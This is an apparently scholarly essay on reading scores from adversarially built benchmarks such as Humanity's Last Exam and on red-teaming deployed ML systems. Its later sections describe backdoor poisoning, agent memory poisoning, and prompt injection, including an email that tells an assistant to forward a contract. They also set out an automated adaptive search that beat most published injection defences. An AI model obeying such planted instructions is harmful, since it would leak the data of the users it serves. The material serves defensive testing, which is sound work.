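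ABench's questions are fixed, and Yang and colleagues warn that the benchmark may become less effective if the questions end up in future models' training data. New rounds of questions would help, as Dynabench's designers intended, but experts would have to write each round by hand, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to scale.

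## Reading a score from a test set built to defeat a model

A model that gets 40% on an adversarial test set might get 95% of ordinary questions right, yet researchers who later run new models on the set often quote the scores as if they came from an ordinary test. To interpret the 40%, a reader has to know which model the set's builders were trying to defeat, how closely the tested model resembles it, and how many of the official answers are wrong.

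### Why the score means little by itself

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers had become so wary of hype that they understated what their models could do. One of his main examples was the misreading of scores from adversarially collected test sets.

Bowman's argument relies only on the fact that every model makes some mistakes. Suppose a model answers 99.9% of questions correctly. Patient writers can still find 1,000 that it gets wrong, and it scores 0% on a test of those questions. A model that answers only 60% correctly would also score 0% on a test made from its own failures, so the score can't be measuring ability. Bowman adds that any model similar enough to the one the test was built to defeat should also do very badly, however able it is.

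The argument applies to people too. In many language tasks, annotators disagree because the question calls for judgement, so even a careful, well-qualified reader will sometimes differ from the majority. If a test contained only the items on which one such reader differed, she would score 0%, but that wouldn't show that she can't read. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

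That is clearly true of the target and its near copies. An unrelated model doesn't have to score zero, but its score still depends on how the builders chose the questions. Scores also depend on selection when a dataset is filtered with AFLite, which removes the items that weak classifiers find easy. This filtering doesn't force any full-strength model to start at 0%, but Bowman points out that it can still distort scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test.

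Bowman found several papers that cited Adversarial NLI without mentioning that its writers were trying to fool a model. One used it as evidence that language models ignore negation, and another as evidence that they struggle with numerical reasoning. A set of failures can't support these claims. Suppose writers try 1,000 statements containing a negation and the model gets 50 wrong, then try 100 statements about dates and it gets 40 wrong. A test set made of those 90 failures contains more negations than dates, even though the model failed on only 5% of the negations and 40% of the dates. A reader who sees only the test set would wrongly conclude that the model is worse at negation.

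### When the failures belong to an older model

A result can also mislead because models have changed since it was published. Bowman's example is the 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who built two adversarial test sets by using a simple algorithm to add distracting sentences to passages from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset. The additions fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. Those systems had learned the task from scratch. Models developed soon afterwards were first trained on large amounts of general text, and they did much better on the same two sets. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

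| Model | Year | Ordinary questions | Harder adversarial set | Easier adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harder set, the gap to a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years, but other papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen that used that result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

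Part of the problem is that studying a model's weaknesses takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and half examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. Anyone surveying the literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one small set of commonsense puzzles, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

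This mistake is easier to correct than the one about Adversarial NLI, because anyone with a newer model can run it on Jia and Liang's passages and report the new score. With Adversarial NLI, rerunning a target model on the test set made from its own failures only confirms that it fails.

### Can these sets at least rank models?

Bowman accepts that adversarial test sets can help researchers understand the limits of existing models and training data. A verified failure proves that the model can fail in that way, and a researcher can read a few hundred failures to find out what still goes wrong, provided she doesn't treat the proportions of different kinds of failure as error rates.

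He also limits his argument to absolute scores. He says that whether an adversarial set can show that one model is better than another is a largely separate issue, for which he cites his 2021 paper with George Dahl on how to fix language benchmarks. Separating the two seems reasonable at first, because an exam can be unfairly hard and still rank the students correctly, as long as it is equally unfair to all of them.

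*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, which Bowman co-wrote, tested whether that condition holds. The researchers used 18 language models of varying strength and four datasets, two for natural language inference (MNLI and SNLI) and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning. They used each model in turn as the target for AFLite-style filtering, then ran all 18 on the remaining questions. If the filtered tests had been equally unfair to every model, the models would have ranked in much the same order whichever one was the target.

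Filtering made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest target, none scored above 45%, when guessing would give about 33%. Stronger targets generally left harder questions, although the weakest models improved slightly on three of the datasets as the target got stronger. One explanation the researchers offer is that filtering with a weak target keeps the questions that defeat the simple rules of thumb weak models rely on.

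On the two inference datasets, filtering with strong targets badly disrupted the ranking of the models. On the commonsense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed with the target. Some of this variation is probably noise. After filtering with the strongest targets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the inference datasets, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. If 1,000 questions remained, sampling error alone could shift a score of 40% by about three points in either direction.

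Noise is a poor explanation for why the target models dropped in rank. When the researchers filtered a dataset with the same pretrained model that they then tested, that model usually fell several places, except when it was among the weakest and had little or no room to fall. No model rose. The tested version and the version used for filtering were trained separately on the task, so sharing a pretrained starting point was enough to cause the drop.

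Filtering also favoured disputed questions. Five annotators had labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI evaluation sets, and the official answer was the one chosen by at least three. The stronger the target, the less the annotators had agreed on the questions that survived. They had agreed strongly on the questions that the filter removed in its first pass. The surviving questions might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't distinguish these cases. The researchers think disputed questions can still be useful if models have to predict how human opinion divides, but marking a single answer as correct is a poor way to score them. They also considered filtering with several targets at once. That might spread the penalty more fairly, but it wouldn't remove the preference for disputed questions, which appeared with every target.

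The evidence on test sets written by people is more limited. In rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models trained on SNLI and MNLI scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance, so its score must largely reflect how the builders chose the questions. On AdversarialQA, stronger models still did better than weaker ones. The study draws no firm conclusions because only two of the models it tested had served as targets for human writers.

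A ranking from an adversarial set is therefore most believable when the models differ a lot, score well above chance, and aren't related to the target. Researchers often want to compare models that meet none of these conditions, such as a target and its slightly improved successor.

### Why wrong answers pile up

When a question's official answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the scoring program marks the model wrong. A test builder who keeps only the questions the model fails will therefore keep nearly every question with a wrong official answer and discard most of the sound ones.

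Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidate questions, 300 of which have the wrong official answer. The target model contradicts the official answer on 95% of those 300, usually because the model is right, and happens to agree with it on the other 5%. The builder keeps the questions where the model disagrees with the official answer, including 285 where the official answer is wrong. The number of sound questions kept depends on how good the model is.

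| | Target right on 90% of sound questions | Target right on 97% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions kept | 970 | 291 |
| Questions with wrong answers kept | 285 | 285 |
| Total kept | 1,255 | 576 |
| Share with wrong answers | 23% | 49% |
| Share after a check that catches 80% of wrong answers | 6% | 16% |

The original pool had an error rate of 3%. With the better target, nearly half of the test set is wrong, although nobody has been any more careless. In general, if a share *e* of the candidates have wrong answers, the target contradicts a share *c* of those, and it is right on a share *a* of the sound questions, then

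$$\text{share of the test set with wrong answers} = \frac{ec}{ec + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

As *a* approaches 1, the sound questions disappear and the share approaches 100%. Builders who make a test harder by switching to a stronger target therefore also need better checking.

A check that catches 80% of the 285 wrong answers leaves 57. If the checkers don't throw out any sound questions, the error rate falls to 6% for the weaker target but only to 16% for the stronger one. If they also reject a tenth of the sound questions for being hard, the stronger target's rate rises to 18%. To get back to the original 3% with the stronger target, the checkers would have to catch about 97% of the wrong answers.

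These errors also limit the scores later models can get. On the unchecked 576-question set, a perfect model would agree with the answer key on only the 291 sound questions and score 51%. A model that answered half of the sound questions correctly would score about 25%. Readers might easily take either score as a measure of how much models still need to improve.

Adversarial NLI shows a similar trend. When the target model was stronger, verifiers failed to confirm a larger share of its apparent errors. The verifiers could catch these cases because the task needs only ordinary reading. Checking is much harder when the questions are too difficult for most people.

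### Building Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is an academic test designed to still be useful now that leading models scored above 90% on older ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. The public version has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a private set to check whether developers have fitted their models too closely to the public one.

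Each question had to pass a test against a group of models before contributors could submit it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried those without images. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. For multiple choice, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

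Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review selected the best. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so a reviewer could approve a question without confirming its answer. Contributors also had good reason to get questions accepted, since the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

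By the earlier arithmetic, if 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, and the models' answers differed from 95% of those, about 2,000 (15%) of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong answers. The 3% is an assumption, but it seems modest for questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam directly conflicted with published research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI-assisted analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

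FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson, of which scientists have only ever made five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it counts as noble, and that published figures for the noble gases on Earth leave it out. "Radon" might have been a more defensible answer, but the screening would have marked a model wrong for giving it.

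Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. Before release, they had asked experts to audit a sample of 300 questions, used the results to find and fix similar problems elsewhere, and then audited another 300. From the second audit they estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four points. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%.

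The gap between 18% and 29% seems to come mostly from how each group counted. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author respond. They say that counting every question with at least one dissenting expert would have raised their figure from 18% to 25%, just below the range FutureHouse reported. They defend their stricter rule by citing cases where one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm.

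These are fair reasons not to call a disputed answer wrong. But the organisers asked for unambiguous answers that experts in the field would accept, and by that standard an 18% disagreement rate is high. When only a question's author can defend its answer, a model that misses it has done no worse than other experts would.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, came across the problem while preparing an experiment on whether models can check one another's reasoning. Of the 99 physics questions they closely reviewed, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They had picked text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so the rate may not hold for physics as a whole. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depends on an assumed maximum number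 of loading cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and models suggested and checked further changes. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

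Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scoring, and a question could be uncertain because the team lacked the expertise to judge it, so it doesn't follow that 73% of the exam is wrong. The test results allow a better estimate. In the table, "repaired questions" are those where the team changed the question or the official answer, and all scores are for text-only questions.

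| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
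| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the repaired questions. If the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones must make up about 10/38 of the total, or 26%. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. These estimates are well above the 15.4% from Phan and colleagues, perhaps because Zhai and colleagues describe no step in which the original authors could object.

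Some of the repairs are debatable. One computing question is how often a model should accept text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The official answer was slightly less than always, because different routines on a chip round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly always, which is right in theory, but an engineer might defend the original answer.

The results also fit the arithmetic about selection in that, after the corrections, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. A sound question got into the exam only if it was hard for the screening models, but a question with a wrong answer could get in even if it was easy, and models can solve an easy question once someone fixes its answer. The repair process may also have contributed to the higher scores, since models helped with it and Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only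 in subjects where they could check the answers reliably.

The test's wrong answers had lowered every model's score a good deal but barely affected the ranking. Correcting them separated two models that had tied and narrowed some gaps, such as the one between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, which shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than its rivals. Small differences in the table deserve some caution, because the gains reported in the paper's text differ from the table's by up to about one point.

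### Scores at launch and a year later

The scores that Phan and colleagues published for the first models look very different. These are also for text-only questions.

| Model | Helped screen the questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
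| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. The screening models still scored above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on another try, and because some questions are multiple choice. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The comparison between o1 and o3-mini shows how hard these scores are to interpret. The organisers discarded questions that o1 answered correctly but did not screen them against o3-mini, so o3-mini's lead could come from selection alone. But o3-mini was far ahead in mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and behind in chemistry and the humanities. Since o1 helped screen every subject, selection should have lowered its score in all of them, so o3-mini probably was better at mathematics.

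Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can also make it look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 90% confidence in each answer and is right 90% of the time. If a builder keeps only the questions it got wrong, the model will still report 90% confidence on them, but its accuracy will be zero. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found that all of them were badly overconfident, which they took as a sign that models don't recognise their limits. Selection may explain some of this overconfidence but not all of it, because the models that took no part in the screening were overconfident too.

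In the year after launch, the best score rose from 13% to 40%. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 2% to 33%, but this fifteenfold increase is a misleading measure of improvement because the builders' screening had pushed GPT-4o's score towards zero. The later models' scores are more informative because those models were not used in the screening, though they may share some weaknesses with the models that were. The later models may also have been trained on the public questions.

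Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. None of the models that Zhai and colleagues tested passed 50%, even with corrected answers, but newer models have since come out. Yeadon and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right in 65% of their combined attempts at 79 physics questions. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers had corrected 14 of the official answers and dropped badly posed questions.

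### Checks for a reader

According to Bowman, anyone who reports that a model failed a test should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. He applies this rule only to failures because developers deliberately carry over successes, but not failures, from one generation of models to the next.

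A reader can go further with a few quick checks:

1. Look up which models the builders used for screening, and set aside their scores and those of their close relatives.
2. Work out what guessing would score. A result well below that says more about how the builders chose the questions than about the model.
3. Find out how many attempts it took to collect the failures. The 13,000 questions that stumped the models in Humanity's Last Exam came from more than 70,000 attempts.
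4. Compare the gap between two models with the sampling error. On 2,500 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of about two points either way.
5. See whether the ranking holds on a corrected version or a private set.
6. Look for an audit of the answers by someone other than the builders, and use it to estimate the highest score an honest model could get. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, that is about 80%. A model that scores 95% on such a test has probably learned the answer key.

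## Testing a deployed system against attackers

The tester of a deployed system imitates an attacker as well as her budget allows. She then reports how often the attacks succeed and how much the defences hinder ordinary users.

### Writing the threat model

The first step is to list what needs protecting. Suppose a company gives its staff a language-model assistant that can read their email and calendars, send messages and delete files. The company wants to protect its confidential mail, its files and its reputation with the customers the assistant writes to. The model's accuracy matters only when an error puts one of these at risk.

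The threat model then describes one attacker at a time.

| Part | Question | Possible answer for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What does he want to happen? | A confidential message reaches an outside address |
| Knowledge | What does he know about the system? | The product's name and public documentation, but not the model's parameters |
| Access | What can he send, and what can he see? | He can email any employee, and sees only whether the stolen message arrives |
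| Cost | What would he spend in money, time and skill? | A few days of one person's work |
| Tries | How often can he try before someone stops him? | About 50 emails |

Testers need a separate threat model for an employee who wants to read a colleague's mail, because the employee can type requests to the assistant and watch what it does.

Researchers often leave out what an attack costs the attacker. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers take the cheapest route to their goal and give up if every route costs too much. On this view, any attack succeeds with enough resources, and the purpose of a defence is to make attacks more expensive. They examined the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's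 own labour.

Most papers measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues note that both teams relied on their own expertise. Phishing pages are often short-lived, so a real attacker might well prefer the faster method, although the order of submission doesn't show how many hours each team worked.

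### The main classes of attack

The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy that helps testers check whether they have missed a kind of attacker. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), covers both predictive systems, such as classifiers, and generative ones, such as chatbots. It keeps the older division of attackers' goals into integrity, availability and privacy, and for generative systems it adds misuse, where someone gets round the limits a developer has placed on a model.

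| Class of attack | What the attacker controls | What he gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The inputs to a finished model | A wrong output that suits him |
| Poisoning | Some of the training data, or the model or its source code | A model that fails in general, or only on inputs he chooses |
| Extraction | Only his own queries | Private facts about the training data, or a working copy of the model |
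| Prompt injection | Text that a language model will read | A system that follows his instructions |

**Evasion.** An outsider can send queries to a model and use its answers to search for an input that fools it. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some methods use the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final answer, so a tester should give the simulated attacker only the outputs a real one would see. The tester should also check that the altered input would work in practice. Two studies of network security found that attack methods from image research produced data that no real network traffic could contain.

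**Poisoning** a model's training data to make it worse at everything is usually easy to notice, because the model's ordinary accuracy drops. A *backdoor* is harder to notice. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and relabeled those pictures as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then put any picture with that patch into the chosen class. An ordinary test set contains no such pictures, so the classifier's accuracy on it can look normal.

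Real poisoning attacks have mostly targeted systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after users began teaching it to post abuse. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. A tester should therefore find out whether outsiders can add to the data a system retrains on.

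**Extraction.** In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, so one simple method is to guess that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is lower than the average for training examples. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

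An attacker can also use queries to build a model that behaves much like the original. He can then study the copy, so keeping the original's parameters secret doesn't reliably prevent white-box attacks. Protection against one kind of extraction may not help with another. For example, *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model's output, protects the training records but doesn't stop someone from copying the model.

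**Prompt injection.** A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. If an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward a contract, the assistant may forward it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from a *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. An attacker using prompt injection often can't see the assistant's reply and may have to wait for someone to open his email, so he usually learns less from each try than a person attempting a jailbreak.

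### What real attackers have done

Known attackers have mostly used simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state agencies. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of other people to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get false driving licences accepted as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

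Apruzzese and colleagues looked for more sophisticated attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or the adversarial examples that researchers study. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify thousands of pages (about 9,000 according to the researchers' slides, 4,600 according to the NIST report) and passed them to human analysts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers identified about 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector, using methods criminals have known for decades, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

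Later papers mostly agree. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examined supposedly real attacks, mainly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some wouldn't have achieved anything a real attacker wanted, and others had been carried out by academics without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It points out that outsiders can't see these detectors' gradients and that the detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries.

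This evidence is incomplete because the phishing study looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker who used gradients well, as Biggio's group did in 2013, would aim for a confident wrong answer, so the analysts would never have seen his page. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Victims may also fail to recognise such attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier interviews with practitioners. In a study of 28 organisations, most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Another study interviewed 72 people and found little awareness of the threats, because making the product work came first. The paper's own survey, which had only 12 participants,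 found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning. If few companies would recognise such an attack, a short list of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

The evidence still supports Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that tests limited to tiny pixel changes don't match what attackers do. A wig or a cropped logo changes a picture far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. Someone testing a phishing detector should try cropping, masking and blurring first. Small-change tests matter more for security when attackers can obtain the model or a good copy of it and would benefit from going unnoticed.

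### Testing the whole system

A model is usually one part of a larger system, and the other parts can stop an attack or introduce vulnerabilities of their own. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a system of several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries to learn how a model behaves. Deep learning is most useful in the innermost layer, which few events reach. The system combines evidence from several layers and delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which changes made a difference.

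A tester who sends 10,000 queries straight to the innermost model is doing something no spammer can, so her result may make the system look weaker than it is. It could also make the system look stronger than it is, because a real attacker may bypass the model altogether, for example by taking over an account that the outer layers trust.

Testing each layer separately and multiplying the miss rates can underestimate how many attacks get past all the layers. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when several guardrails were combined.

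Systems that act on a user's behalf, called *agents*, also store information between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack and by how long the attack takes. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts for each category are uncertain. A document that an agent reads today can alter its stored memory and change what it does weeks later in an unrelated session. In one of the studies Chu covers, researchers who could only send queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions, and a tester who resets the agent after every attempt can't detect them.

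A realistic test of the office assistant would use a copy of the whole product, including its filters, tools, permissions and memory, with staff accounts full of invented mail. The tester would count an attack as successful only if the confidential message reached the outside address, even if the model's reply contained a worrying sentence.

### Letting the attacker adapt

Many developers test a defence by running a fixed list of known attacks against it, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence before choosing a method.

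Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

For the prompt-injection defences, they mainly used an automated search:

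1. A language model proposes several texts that might make the target system carry out the attacker's task.
2. The program runs the system on each text and records what happens.
3. A second language model rates how close each text came to succeeding.
4. The program gives some of the earlier texts, with their ratings, back to the first model, which tries to improve on them.

The researchers ran the search on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The search could make up to 800 queries per goal. The fixed attack used for comparison was a standard text supplied with AgentDojo.

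The Spotlighting defence uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that look for hostile text. MELON runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. In the table, "tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the system completed, and the other columns give attack success rates.

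| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
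| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without any defence. If a developer added a defence and reported an attack success rate of 0%, the figure would be accurate but would not show whether the defence had helped. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

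Small differences in the table mean little, because with 80 tasks a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Spotlighting lowered the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is too large a fall to be sampling error alone. Nasr and colleagues still conclude that defences of this type add no robustness, and they expect a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini. They ran the search only once per task and say that results vary a lot between runs, so it seems to be an open question whether Spotlighting makes that model more robust.

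They attacked some of the other defences by training a language model to write better attacks, rewarding it when it made progress. These attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The search raised that rate to 96%.

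The attack also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it. Keeping the design secret would have lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but only until the design leaked.

These success rates don't predict how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they let the search use the detector's confidence scores. An outsider who emails the office assistant would see much less. The results also don't cover systems that decide on every action before reading any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left these out because most of the attacks they had chosen would be bound to fail. Such systems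 can handle only a limited range of tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email to know what to do next.

Even so, the successful searches needed few queries. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The successful texts were mostly in ordinary language, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategies among them. They consider gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend against using them. Their findings don't conflict with the evidence that real attackers guess, because a persistent person who guesses and watches the results is already an adaptive attacker against these systems.

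An automated attacker can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one experiment, the attacking model earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it but didn't defeat the defence in any useful sense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand for this reason, and a tester should check at least a sample.

### One try and many tries

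Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In its 40 challenges, based on AgentDojo tasks, contestants wrote texts to plant in material that an agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process.

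The researchers compared people with the automated search on the 29 challenges that both had attempted. The contestants together beat all 29, while the search beat 69% of them. Three contestants tried every challenge. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. This is fairly good evidence that a large group of people finds attacks that one run of a program misses, but not that a typical person does, because the group was credited with a challenge if any one contestant beat it.

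In the same contest, 11.1% of the texts submitted against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded when it had no defence, and 0.4% succeeded when it was defended by MELON. For a few combinations of model and defence the rate was 0.0%, which must be due to rounding because contestants beat every challenge. A developer could therefore honestly report that attacks on the MELON system succeeded only 0.4% of the time, even though attackers had beaten it.

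The first figure is the chance that one submission works, averaged over everyone who took part, including beginners and people who sent the same thing repeatedly. The critic's figure is the chance that somebody reaches the goal eventually. If every try had an independent 0.4% chance, 500 tries would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. But tries are rarely independent, for several reasons:

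- **Attackers learn.** A contestant who sees the agent hesitate can build on whatever caused it, so later tries have a better chance than earlier ones.
- **Failures repeat.** Twenty versions of a bad idea may all fail for the same reason.
- **Successes repeat.** Shorter texts earned more points, so contestants who had found one that worked kept trimming it and submitting it again.

Repeated successes can raise the success rate per submission without making the system any easier to beat. They may explain why some defences appeared to help attackers. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Differences in who attempted each version could also have caused this gap.

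The automated search's queries also depended on one another, since later ones were mostly variations on earlier ones. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, although it was allowed 800. Nasr and colleagues think several fresh starts would have worked better, so eight runs of 100 queries might beat more challenges than one run of 800.

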